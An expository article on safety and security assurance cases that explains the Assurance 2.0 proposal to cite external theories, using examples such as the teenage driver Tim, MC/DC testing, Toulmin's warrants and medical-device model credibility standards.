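# Assurance cases that cite external theories

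## Assurance cases and why their arguments grow too large

An assurance case is the argument, evidence and supporting documents that an organisation uses to justify a claim that a system is safe, secure or otherwise fit for use. An assurance case for a safety claim is usually called a safety case. In Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before they can be certified and approved, as Habli, Hawkins and Alexander noted in *Safety Cases* (2021). According to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), medical device makers also use safety cases, as do car makers, who use them to show that they comply with ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles.

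Much of the reasoning in an assurance case depends on specialist knowledge, such as what a test method can reveal or what a cryptographic proof covers. The people who write the case can explain and defend that knowledge inside the argument, or they can cite a separate body of work that specialists maintain. The fullest proposal for citing it comes from Robin Bloomfield (of the safety consultancy Adelard and City, University of London) and John Rushby (of the research institute SRI International), who call their method Assurance 2.0. They propose it because of how the arguments in these cases work and how large they become.

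According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating reviews of assurance cases, a system's developers normally write and review its case themselves, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) explain that developers have to satisfy themselves about every aspect of the system, while evaluators do not redo that work but need to understand why the system should be safe, follow the overall argument and examine the parts that worry them. Evaluators then decide, or recommend, whether the system may go into service. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to finish with a "sentencing statement", a written account of how they understood the system, what they thought of the case and what they decided.

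Older methods of assurance had no explicit argument. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but does not explain why meeting them is enough. In the guidelines' favor, Rushby (2015) notes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that when he wrote, nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements for the software. But a good record with earlier designs is weak support for a new kind of system or analysis, so in those cases somebody has to explain the rationale.

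Testing alone cannot replace the argument. The rules for commercial aircraft require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operational life of all airplanes of a type, or about one failure in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that, without other information, tests would have to run for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to support that rate. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. Engineers therefore combine tests with reviews, analyses and knowledge of the design, and use the argument to explain how these together support the safety claim.

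### Claims, steps and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of something people observed, measured or analysed. An argument step connects a parent claim to the subclaims or evidence beneath it, with a written justification of why the parent follows from them. Together, the steps form a rough tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. It is not a strict tree because one subclaim can support several parents.

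*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives a small example about software testing. The parent claim is that the test process is sound. It has three subclaims: the test oracle (whatever judges whether a test result is correct) is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software being tested is the actual software. The developers support the subclaim about the oracle with a record of its extensive validation against the previous version of the system.

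Two notations for drawing such arguments are widely used. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which comes from Adelard, the claims in this example would be claim nodes, joined through an argument node that holds the justification. The validation record would be an evidence node, and arrows would run from each support to what it supports. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York first developed in the early 1990s, the claims are "goals" in rectangles, the reasoning is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and a circle called a "solution" refers to the validation record. The arrows run the other way, from a goal down to its support. GSN also has symbols for context, assumptions and justifications.

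Rushby sees CAE and GSN as differing more in emphasis than in how they are drawn, with CAE emphasizing the text that justifies each step and GSN the structure of the whole argument. GSN is more widely adopted, according to Diemert and Weber (2026) in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. Neither notation makes an argument any truer. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) states that a GSN diagram only documents what its author asserts, and that readers must judge for themselves whether the support is adequate.

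### Five kinds of step

A step in a free-form argument can have any shape, and authors face what Bloomfield and Rushby call a "bewilderment of choice". Assurance 2.0 allows five kinds of step, called blocks. Bloomfield and Netkachova derived these blocks in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (2014) from the structures they found in real cases.

- Concretion replaces a general claim with a more precise one. "The shutdown system is reliable" becomes "the shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000".
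- Substitution infers a claim about one property or description of the system from a claim about another. "The design is safe, and the code faithfully implements the design" supports "the code is safe".
- Decomposition splits a claim over some list. "The flight controller is safe" becomes separate claims that it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them.
- Calculation works out the value in a claim from values in its subclaims, as when an engineer computes the failure rate of a system from the failure rates of its components.
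- Evidence incorporation ties a claim directly to evidence. A test report supports "the tests covered every requirement".

A typical argument uses concretion near the top to specify what "safe" means, then substitution to move from claims about the system in the abstract to claims about designs and code. Decomposition and calculation can appear anywhere. At the bottom, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for two steps where many authors would write one. Evidence incorporation establishes a claim about what the evidence is ("something measured"), and a substitution above it establishes a claim about what the evidence means ("something useful").

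Their example of statistical testing shows why the separation matters. An analyst has a report that a system passed some number of tests, N, and wants to claim that its probability of failure is below a certain figure. "Passed N tests" is nearly worthless as a measured claim, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures. The analyst has to claim that the system met N successive demands without failure and had no failures at any other time. Only then can a substitution step turn this into a claim about the probability of failure, and that step relies on a statistical model of testing which somebody must show to be valid and correctly applied.

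### Deductive and inductive steps

A step is deductive if the parent claim must be true whenever everything beneath it is true. It is inductive if the subclaims support the parent claim without guaranteeing it. The testing example so far is inductive, because the test process could be unsound for some other reason even if the oracle, the procedure and the software version are all in order.

Assurance 2.0 closes such gaps with a side-claim, an extra claim that must hold for the subclaims to imply the parent. Here it would be that the three listed conditions are the only threats to the soundness of the test process. In a decomposition over hazards, the side-claim would be that the developers have identified all the hazards and have considered them both singly and in combination. Write W for the side-claim, S₁ to Sₙ for the subclaims and C for the parent. The step then has the form

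W → ((S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) → C),

where → means "implies" and ∧ means "and". By elementary logic this is equivalent to

(W ∧ S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) → C.

The side-claim is logically another subclaim, and it also needs its own evidence or argument. Authors keep it separate because, unlike the other subclaims, it is usually about whether this way of reasoning is legitimate rather than about the system.

Bloomfield and Rushby favor deductive steps because they think every inductive step "harbors an anonymous doubt", and they would rather have the doubt named. When authors cannot make a step deductive, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) tells them to flag it as inductive and give it special care.

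This is less of a departure than it seems from Rushby's 2015 view that an assurance case is an inductive argument and cannot provide unequivocal proof. In the later papers, the premises of a case are still plausible rather than certain, so its conclusion can be at most plausible. An author can make almost any inductive step deductive by adding a side-claim that nothing else matters, but a sceptic will then doubt the side-claim. This mostly improves the bookkeeping, but that is useful because the argument now records the doubt, and somebody must either support the side-claim or leave it visibly unsupported.

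### Defeaters, and when to stop

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step in the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a conclusion without showing that it is false. The evidence about the test oracle has an undercutting defeater, because the oracle was validated for the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, even slightly, the validation does not show how the oracle performs on the changed requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence has no value without further information about the changes.

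Developers who meet a defeater can show that it is mistaken, or change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. Sometimes they can do neither. For example, a system that tolerates two simultaneous faults might suffer three, and no argument can rule that out. The developers may then record a residual doubt, provided they have examined how likely and how harmful the event would be and judged the risk negligible.

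Bloomfield and Rushby require a finished case to provide indefeasible justification, a term from epistemology. A justification is indefeasible when its support is so good, and the search for objections so thorough, that the people responsible are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. They allow developers and evaluators to stop work once the case meets this standard, but not before.

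The rule is hard to apply because it partly concerns doubts that nobody has thought of yet. In the interviews for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), when to stop looking for defeaters came up as an open problem. Assurance 2.0 is also not common practice. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method, cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence in a case.

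### How the argument outgrows its readers

Arguments start to grow too large in their side-claims and justifications. Suppose the evidence is that tests achieved MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage), a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the logical decisions in a program. The developers want to conclude from this that the code contains nothing unreachable or unintended, and a reader may fairly ask why that follows. To answer inside the argument, the authors must explain how the method works, how testers measure the coverage, what can go wrong and which conclusions the method can support. They must then support each of these points with its own subclaims and evidence, even though none of this is about the particular system. They must do the same for hazard analysis, static analysis (examining code without running it) and every other technique they use. Indefeasibility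 requires still more argument, since any credible doubt about a method is also a credible doubt about the case.

Even an everyday assurance case can grow too large. In a tutorial by Michael Holloway of NASA, a father wants an assurance case that his son's teenage friend Tim is a safe driver. Holloway rests the claim on four points: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accident, has a reputation for driving safely and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how anyone knows that these four points are the most important ones, or that they are sufficient. A proper answer would need statistics, historical data and research on risk among young male drivers, and putting all of it into the argument would make the part about Tim hard to find.

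Real assurance arguments are already large. Diemert and Weber compared the sizes of six published arguments, including one for a protection system at CERN's Large Hadron Collider and one for a medical ventilator. The arguments ranged from 261 to 503 nodes, with an average of 370 that included 144 claims, 110 items of evidence and 99 defeaters. The counts don't separate nodes about the system from nodes that defend a method, so they don't show how much of the size comes from specialist explanation. For an argument of about 350 nodes, Diemert and Weber estimate that one pass with a numerical method of assessing confidence takes between 13 and 26 hours, depending on the method. They assume an average of five minutes per item of evidence, which seems optimistic when the item is the record of a whole test campaign. With the documents that accompany the diagram, a large case can run to hundreds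 of pages.

Excessive length has done harm in practice, or at least has accompanied other serious faults. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official review of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, recalled that its safety case "missed obvious risks" while producing a great deal of paper to say that the aircraft was safe. His list of faults in the military safety cases of the time begins with "bureaucratic length" and "obscure language", followed by a failure to see the important points among the details. It also includes routine outsourcing and exercises done purely for compliance, so shortening the Nimrod case would not by itself have fixed it. But a reader who cannot find the main line of an argument will struggle to notice what is missing from it.

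The other limit is expertise. Rushby thought it impractical for one person to develop and manage a large case, and GSN lets several people share the work by dividing the case into modules, but this does not make any of them a specialist in MC/DC. Different cases may depend on the driving habits of young men, plans for radiation therapy or the explosive bolts of a spacecraft, and Bloomfield and Rushby think it unreasonable to expect a case's developers and evaluators to be expert in every topic it touches. If the developers write the specialist parts anyway, reviewers who know the field no better must approve an amateur account of it. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather have specialists write and review that material as a separate theory, which the argument can cite.

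## What an external theory is and how an argument cites one

An external theory is a self-contained body of specialist knowledge that justifies one or more steps in an argument but is developed and reviewed outside it. The word "theory" has a looser meaning here than in science. Bloomfield and Rushby use it for the description of an assurance method, such as static analysis, or of a kind of subsystem, such as the function that holds an aircraft at a set altitude. The description includes the reasons the method or subsystem works as claimed, so a theory contains its own assurance argument, written in general terms.

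Bloomfield and Rushby decide what to put outside the argument by looking for "a single topic, with its own methods, knowledge, notations and documentation". MC/DC testing qualifies because it has its own literature, measuring tools and vocabulary. Hazard analysis also qualifies. A manufacturer's reasons for giving its pump two valves instead of three do not qualify, because nobody outside the project has studied them. They think that most of the knowledge in a case existed before anyone started writing the case, so its authors mainly have to select that knowledge.

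The criterion identifies candidates to move out of the argument but doesn't show which are worth moving. Bloomfield and Rushby also apply it to models and collections of evidence, which they want to keep outside the argument as well.

### Models, evidence, assumptions and standards

A model describes the system from some point of view, such as its timing, its power consumption or its functions. Models give claims a definite meaning. For example, the claim "The tests show that the system performs correctly" has no definite meaning until somebody has described what correct performance is. A theory, by contrast, need not mention any particular system. The theory of MC/DC, for instance, does not depend on any particular aircraft.

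Evidence, like a model, is about the particular system. For a test campaign, what Bloomfield and Rushby call "evidence assembly" includes running the tests, combining the results, and packaging them with information about the test oracle, the test platform and the software version. They suggest sealing the package with a cryptographic checksum to preserve its integrity. If engineers rerun a few tests, they update the package and leave the argument unchanged. The theory explains why results like these would support a claim.

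People often need a theory before they can collect evidence. DO-178C calls for developers to show that they control how software is loaded onto the aircraft, "with appropriate safeguards". An inspector can check every file, but somebody first has to explain which safeguards are appropriate and why. Similarly, in formal verification, a proof that certain code meets its specification is evidence about that code, while the reasons for trusting proofs from the tool that produced it are a theory.

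An assumption is a claim that the authors mark as accepted without argument. Citing a theory is different because somebody has argued for the theory elsewhere, and the authors have to show that that argument is good enough to rely on. However, Bloomfield and Rushby let authors leave a side-claim unsupported as an explicit assumption. If the side-claim is that the theory is credible, the citation gives no more support than any other assumption.

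Standards bodies tell developers what to do or produce, often without giving reasons. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra think relying on compliance works well in stable fields with long experience, and less well where technology changes fast. Bloomfield and Rushby would like standards bodies to deliver theories instead of guidelines. A developer who had to depart from a standard could then work out which conclusions were at risk.

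### Separate confidence arguments

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed a different way to shorten arguments. They complained that authors include anything that might bear on safety, so arguments ramble and necessary parts go missing in the volume of material. They proposed writing two arguments instead. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how its design and operation control each hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument.

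"Assurance claim points", drawn as black rectangles on the lines of a GSN diagram, link the safety argument to the confidence argument. At each point, the safety argument relies on an assertion that some subclaims are enough for their parent, that some context (such as a list of hazards) is appropriate, or that some evidence supports its claim. The confidence argument gives the grounds for that assertion, the gaps in what people know about it, and the reasons why the remaining gaps are tolerable.

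Hawkins and colleagues use an insulin pump as their example. The safety argument covers hazards such as low blood sugar, electric shock and infection, and it relies on the pump's design document. In the confidence argument, they examine whether that document is trustworthy, including whether a commercial word processor might have corrupted it. They answer that users have reported no such faults in the word processor, and that tests of the pump would expose an error in the document. Readers who only want to know how the pump avoids giving too much insulin can skip the confidence argument.

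A confidence argument concerns the assertions of one particular safety argument, so each new system needs its own confidence argument. A theory exists independently of the system and can be reused for other systems. Suppose the developers of a component cite stress tests. A theory of stress testing could establish whether tests of that type are adequate for the claim, for this and every similar component. The project would still have to show that the testers followed the procedure this time, because no theory could establish that.

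The two ideas are compatible. Hawkins and colleagues require authors to show that evidence is both trustworthy and appropriate to the claim, which is close to showing that a theory is credible and applies. Assurance 2.0 differs in attaching these as side-claims to the step they support, and the parent claim fails without them. Bloomfield, Bishop and Guerra had earlier recommended something closer to the 2011 proposal, with one tree of claims about the system and another about the quality of the case.

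Hawkins and colleagues admit that in a large safety argument it may be impractical to argue for confidence in every assertion, and they suggest starting with the assertions that matter most for reducing risk. Theories ease this problem somewhat, since one defence of a method can serve every step that uses it, but authors still have to show that the method applies at each step. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* has had successors. One of them, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, extends the separate-but-linked pattern to the people who run a system, so that they can concentrate on the operational part.

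### The step that cites a theory

The properties engineers can measure are usually very different from the ones they care about. For example, they can measure what percentage of objects a vision system identifies correctly in tests, but they want to know whether a self-driving car is safe. An assurance argument connects the two in stages, from detailed models of the system to more abstract ones. In a typical stage, the authors claim that property A of model P ensures property B of model Q.

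A step usually changes either the model or the property, but not both. A step from a safe design to safe code changes the model, and a step from test results to a probability of failure changes the property. The reason A ensures B can be long and mathematical, and Bloomfield and Rushby want to keep this reason outside the argument as a theory, T.

Write A(P) for "model P has property A", and B(Q) for "model Q has property B". With credibility and applicability as its side-claims, the citing step has the form

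(T is credible ∧ T applies here ∧ A(P)) → B(Q).

The assurance case has to support each of the three claims on the left. It supports A(P) with evidence or further argument. For credibility, Bloomfield and Rushby mention the theory's authors and reviewers, its acceptance in practice and its previous applications. For applicability, the case shows that P, Q, A and B meet the conditions the theory depends on. Some of these conditions concern a model rather than the physical system. For example, a theory may work only for well-formed specifications, and checking this means examining a document. The argument does not include any of the theory's own reasoning.

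The formula has a weakness, because a credible theory can still be false. Even if experts have reviewed T and engineers have used it for years, B(Q) could be false when all three claims on the left are true. Strictly, the step is deductive only if the first claim is "T is correct", with the reviews and the track record as evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby can accept this weakness because they ask for premises that survive every credible doubt, rather than certain ones. But authors who want to record the doubt where it arises should use the stricter wording.

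Theories typically appear in substitution steps, but other steps can cite them. A theory may justify splitting a claim over the components of a system, or connect evidence to the claim directly above it.

The general idea is older than Assurance 2.0 and appears outside it. In *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)*, Holloway (2023) argues that Sam is eligible to run for President of the United States because Sam is 57, was born in Virginia and has never left the country. The line for reasoning names the requirements in the Constitution, and a separate entry points to the text. Another line, beginning with "unless", lists the exception that voters have already elected Sam twice. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge on their project page that several ideas in their method are not new, but in this case they add a requirement to support the citation. Holloway's argument has no premise that the Constitution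 is authoritative, and readers are unlikely to need one, but they will want such a premise when an argument cites a statistical model that few people have used.

### Toulmin's warrant and backing

The distinction between facts and the rule that connects them to a conclusion comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his best-known example, a speaker claims that Harry is a British subject on the grounds that he was born in Bermuda. If asked why that matters, the speaker gives a warrant, the rule that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. If somebody challenges the rule, the speaker cites its backing, the British Nationality Acts. Toulmin called exceptions to the rule, such as a later change of nationality, conditions of rebuttal.

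In a citing step, A(P) is the ground and B(Q) is the claim. The warrant is the general rule that anything like P with property A may be taken to ensure B, and the backing is the theory's case for that rule. Bishop and colleagues made a similar comparison for CAE, where the argument node combines warrant and backing. Assurance 2.0 separates them again when the node only applies the rule and cites the theory that backs it.

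Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, stresses that a warrant must be general. "If Harry was born in Bermuda, he is British" is not a warrant, because it covers only Harry. Hitchcock says that Toulmin never explained this requirement, and suggests that people need to be able to justify a rule independently of the case they apply it to. The same requirement makes external theories possible. Specialists can develop and test a rule about young drivers without having heard of Tim, but they can do little with a bare assertion that certain facts are enough to support a conclusion about Tim.

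Hitchcock points out that one argument usually fits several possible warrants, some wider than others, and that a wider one may lack backing. For example, nationality law backs a warrant about men born in Bermuda, but not one that also covers chickens born there. Whoever writes a theory must likewise choose whether it is about young men, all new drivers or everyone on the road. A wider theory serves more cases but takes more work to justify, so no single level of generality is right.

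On Hitchcock's reading of Toulmin, a warrant permits an inference and is never itself a premise. In Assurance 2.0, by contrast, Bloomfield and Rushby treat each step, with its side-claim, as a premise in an informal proof. This lets a reviewer attach a defeater to the side-claim and ask for evidence, but it gives facts about the system and facts about the reasoning the same logical role. Drawing the side-claim separately restores some of the distinction.

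The distinction between grounds and warrants helps authors only if they can apply it in practice. Hitchcock tested it on 50 arguments sampled at random from books in a university library, and he had no difficulty separating the two in 49 of them. He made the judgments himself, and these were not safety arguments, so the result shows only that the distinction is usable in ordinary prose.

### The teenage driver, with and without a theory

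The example of Tim, the teenage driver, comes from Holloway's *Understanding Assurance Cases* (2020). Bloomfield and Rushby rework it, noting that Holloway used it as an illustration and was not recommending its structure. The father's subclaims cover Tim's legal qualification to drive, accident record, reputation and current circumstances.

If the father defends the choice of topics inside the argument, he needs a side-claim that the four together are enough, and further claims to support it. He might have to argue that young men without past accidents are less likely to have one soon, that a reputation among friends reflects how somebody drives, and that personal troubles affect driving. He would also have to argue that nothing he left out, such as driving at night or with a car full of friends, matters enough to change the answer. He would need data for each of these claims, and would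 have to defend the data too.

Now suppose researchers have developed a theory of how safely young men drive. P and Q are the same model, a description of how young men drive. A is a set of observable properties of a young man, and B is the property of being a safe driver. The father cites the theory for the step from A to B. The table shows what happens to each part of his argument.

| Part of the case | Reasons embedded | Theory cited |
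|---|---|---|
| The four claims about Tim | In the argument | In the argument |
| Tim's licence, accident record and other evidence about him | In the argument | In the argument |
| Why each topic bears on safe driving | In the argument | In the theory |
| Why the four topics are enough | In the argument | In the theory |
| Statistics and research on young drivers | In the argument | In the theory |
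| The research is good enough to rely on | Spread over many claims | In the argument, as a credibility claim |
| The research covers a driver like Tim on a trip like this | Often left unsaid | In the argument, as an applicability claim |

The father needs the applicability claim even if he embeds the national statistics in his argument instead of citing an external theory, because the statistics still have to fit Tim. An author who has just spent several pages on the statistics can easily forget to say that they do.

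Citing a theory can also change the subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby think the theory might well identify the same four properties that Holloway chose, but it might not. If the research showed that passengers matter more than reputation, the father would need a claim about who else will be in the car. So he has to consult the theory before he settles the argument's structure.

A theory built on statistics would most naturally support a claim about rates, such as that young men with these four properties have few accidents. "Tim is a safe driver" is a stronger claim, so the father should first use a concretion step to replace it with one the theory can support, perhaps that Tim's chance of an accident on this trip is below some figure.

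Bloomfield and Rushby mention that the four topics could also be treated as hazards that young male drivers pose, which a hazard analysis would be expected to find. Hazard analysis is a form of evidence assembly, so the topics would enter through an evidence incorporation step instead of a substitution. The father would cite the list of hazards, support a claim that a competent team had produced it by an accepted method, and argue over the hazards one by one.

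*The Friendly Argument Notation* has an aviation example of this form, in which the hazard analysis itself stays outside the argument. The conclusion is that an aircraft's hazards have been identified and adequately described. Holloway's premises are that a hazard assessment took place, that suitable people followed standard practice, that they had accurate details of the aircraft and its operation, that they made accurate assumptions about how the crew would handle hazards, and that regulators endorsed the process. The premises about standard practice and endorsement work like credibility claims, and those about the aircraft and crew work like applicability claims.

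For Bloomfield and Rushby the principle is the same either way, since the specialist work is outside the argument in both versions. But a sceptic would question the research on young men in general if the argument cites the theory, and how carefully one team did its work if it cites the hazard analysis. A list of hazards also doesn't show that a driver who avoids all of them is safe enough, so the father would still need a reason to believe that.

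### Whether moving the theory out is worth it

The case for externalising theories rests on four premises:

1. An argument that defends every method it uses becomes too large for its readers to follow.
2. Specialists can explain and judge a method better than the people who assemble the case.
3. Knowledge about a method changes at different times from the system, so people should be able to revise the two separately.
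4. Many cases use the same methods, so one defence can serve them all.

Citing a theory moves complexity out of the main argument, but for a single case it probably increases the total amount of material. The research on young drivers is as long as before, the father has two more claims to support, and the theory has to cover young men who are nothing like Tim. The reader still has less to keep in mind when following the main argument, which is a real gain if the theory's conditions are few and easy to check. If the father had to verify forty conditions before he could use the theory, he would have to learn most of it anyway.

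There is only weak evidence that citing an external theory shortens an argument. Hawkins and colleagues reported greater clarity and a smaller core safety argument from their preliminary experience with separate confidence arguments. They gave no measurements, and separating out a confidence argument is different from citing an external theory.

The premise about expertise is stronger. The father cannot properly judge a statistical study of young drivers, wherever it is written down, but if specialists have reviewed it as a theory, at least somebody competent has checked it. Bishop and colleagues often saw software safety cases with a tenuous link between evidence and claim. Naming a theory commits an author to a particular link, which others can look up and dispute. But the father still has to decide whether the theory covers Tim, so its authors need to state its limits in terms he can understand.

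Because an external theory is revised separately from the cases that cite it, researchers who learn something new about young drivers can correct one theory instead of leaving every family with its own outdated copy. The same correction can remove support from a finished case without anyone on that project noticing. Authors can keep the case stable by citing a version of the theory from a specific date, but that version goes out of date just as an embedded copy would. Somebody has to watch for revisions and decide whether the case still holds.

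Bloomfield and Rushby recommend developing even the newly written parts of an argument as reusable theories first. That seems excessive for a one-off system whose reasoning nobody else will need, since reuse saves effort only when there is a second user. Reuse clearly saves effort for common methods, and Bloomfield and Rushby also expect shared theories to replace "homespun" treatments. A mistake in a shared theory affects every case that cites it, but more people have a chance to find the mistake, provided they look for it rather than assume somebody else has.

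Citing a theory may also make the reasoning harder for readers to follow. Bishop and colleagues regard convincing people of safety as both a social and a technical process, in which the case has to persuade a range of stakeholders. If the crucial step gives only the name of a theory, readers must either take the theory on trust or read about it elsewhere.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a theory is outside the argument but still inside the assurance case. The argument links to the theory and must be consistent with it, and evaluators can examine the theory as deeply as they like. The theory must also pass its own assessment. Slides from Bloomfield's firm, NCC Group (2024), describe the positive side of an assessment as "logical soundness of argument plus scientific assessment of theories".

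This reply addresses access, since readers can see everything if they want to, but it doesn't ensure that anyone looks. A hurried evaluator may treat a confident citation as settling the matter. Embedding the reasoning in the argument wouldn't solve this, because the same evaluator could miss a reason among hundreds of nodes. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) argues that a better process will improve safety cases more than new notations and tools will, and he names confirmation bias as one of the weaknesses to address. An author with that bias can pick a convenient theory as easily as convenient evidence.

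Authors can reduce the problem by summarising the theory where they cite it. Assurance 2.0 requires a written justification for every step. In Tim's case, that justification could include a few sentences on why these four topics predict how safely a young man drives, with a link to the research.

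## Claims that a theory is credible

Bloomfield and Rushby list "authors, reviewers, accepted practice, previous applications, etc." as grounds for a theory's credibility, but they do not say how much of each is enough. The four named grounds are mainly signs that other people have examined or used the theory. People writing an assurance case need such signs when they cannot judge the theory's reasoning themselves, but each sign can mislead.

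### What the grounds show

Well-qualified authors are less likely to make elementary mistakes. Evidence of their qualifications includes their publications, their jobs and their experience with the method. For example, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) had four authors, who worked at NASA, the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration, so researchers, manufacturers and the regulator all contributed to it. But the people who know a method best are often those who invented or sell it. A case that relies on the qualifications of a theory's authors should therefore also include what they stand to gain from the theory.

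Reviewers can catch errors that the authors missed, but how much a review shows depends on what the reviewers did. The case should therefore record which version they read, whether they repeated any experiments or proofs, and what they objected to, rather than only that the work was peer-reviewed. Reviewers also usually come from the same field as the authors, so they may miss the same errors.

Accepted practice shows that people can use a method and that regulators tolerate it. An assurance case can show that a method is accepted by citing standards that name it or surveys of practitioners. However, if developers use a method because a standard requires it, their use adds little to the standards committee's reasons for requiring it. Widely used methods can also be misunderstood. Hayhurst and colleagues explained the rationale for MC/DC partly to reduce "well-documented misunderstandings"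 of it, nearly a decade after the aviation guidelines began to require it.

Previous applications are the only ground for credibility that can show the results of using a theory. The evidence would be a list of projects, with how each used the theory and what happened afterwards. The weakness of such lists is that people report successes more often than failures. Bloomfield and Rushby retell a Second World War story that illustrates this problem, though they use it to make a point about evidence in general. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armor to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favor armoring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realized that the figures came only from planes that had survived, and that the planes with heavy engine damage had not come back.

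A large number of applications can also make a theory seem better supported than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that after a run of successful tests, another success is expected and adds little, whereas a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, may add a lot. By the same reasoning, a tenth project by the same company on the same kind of system adds little to the evidence from the first nine.

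### Arguments from expert opinion

Anyone who relies on a theory because of its authors and reviewers is arguing from expert opinion. The philosopher Douglas Walton regarded such arguments as reasonable but provisional. On his account, people may accept what an expert says until somebody raises a critical question that has no good answer. He listed six:

- How credible is the expert as a source?
- Is the claim in the expert's own field?
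- What did the expert assert, and does it imply the claim?
- Is the expert personally reliable, for instance honest and unbiased?
- Do other experts agree?
- Does the expert's assertion rest on evidence?

Bloomfield and Rushby's grounds mostly address the expert's credibility and whether others agree. They don't directly address what the expert asserted, which is where a citation can most easily be mistaken. For example, the father would make this mistake if he took research about accident rates as proof that Tim is safe. Walton's list has no question about previous applications, because people don't apply a single opinion repeatedly the way they apply a theory.

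Developers of an assurance case can use these questions to find defeaters. Walton lets an argument stand until somebody challenges it, while Bloomfield and Rushby expect developers to look for the challenges themselves. Developers who follow their method should answer all six questions before a reviewer asks them.

### When a credible theory is false

A theory can be false even if all six questions have good answers, which is a problem for a method in which every step is meant to be deductive.

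Bloomfield and Rushby reply by treating the argument as an informal proof whose premises need only be "reasonable or plausible", an approach called natural language deductivism. The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the term as a criticism, because she thought the approach poorly described how people argue. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt it "with pride", on the grounds that an assurance case is not a debate. They check separately whether the conclusion follows from the premises (validity) and whether the premises are true (soundness). They accept that fallible people can never know the premises are true, so for soundness they require only indefeasible belief.

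This reply works only with the stricter side-claim, "the theory is correct", which leaves all the doubt in the premise. If the side-claim is "the theory is credible", the premise may be nearly certain, because anyone can look up who reviewed the theory. But the step from that premise to the conclusion is then inductive, and the reply doesn't cover that step. Their papers describe side-claims about credibility, so an assurance case that follows them literally will use the weaker side-claim.

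Under the stricter wording, somebody still has to judge how well the reviews and the track record support the side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby already say that assessing how well evidence supports a claim takes a judgment about justified belief and cannot be done by logic.

Bloomfield and Rushby want evaluators to believe evidence because of what somebody observed, but to believe a reasoning step because they understand its justification. An evaluator who doesn't understand the theory behind a step can't believe the step that way, and has only evidence that competent specialists endorse the theory.

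Small doubts also add up. If a case depends on 20 theories, each 99% likely to be correct, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is only about 82%. "Plausible" is therefore too low a standard for any one theory in a large case, and Bloomfield and Rushby demand indefeasibility to raise it. The reply answers the logical objection, at least with the stricter wording, but it doesn't specify how much support a particular theory needs.

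### Raising the standard with the stakes

Engineers who rely on computer simulations have a more practical answer. A simulation of blood flow, for instance, resembles an external theory because it packages general scientific knowledge that device makers use without redoing the science. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for assessing the credibility of computational models of medical devices. Under this standard, a manufacturer first states the question it needs to answer and the model's role in answering it, which the standard calls the context of use. The manufacturer then estimates the "model risk" from two things:

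- model influence, which is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence
- decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

The higher the risk, the more the manufacturer has to do to verify the model (show that the software solves its equations correctly) and to validate it (show that the results match reality). The standard divides this work into 13 credibility factors, and the manufacturer sets a goal for each.

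Suppose a company simulates how badly a pump damages red blood cells. If surgeons will use the pump for a few hours, and the company also tests it with real blood, an error in the simulation would probably come to light and might do limited harm. If patients will depend on the pump for months, and the simulation replaces most of the blood tests, the same error could kill people. The model may be credible enough for the short operation and not for the long-term implant, even though nobody has changed a line of it. A credibility claim should therefore say what the theory is credible for. (Whether the theory's conditions hold for this pump is a separate question.)

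The US Food and Drug Administration used the same idea of model risk in its 2023 guidance on the credibility of simulations in medical device submissions. The guidance accepts more kinds of evidence, including clinical data and arguments that the model's equations and assumptions are plausible. It is meant for models built on physical or biological mechanisms, not for stand-alone machine learning.

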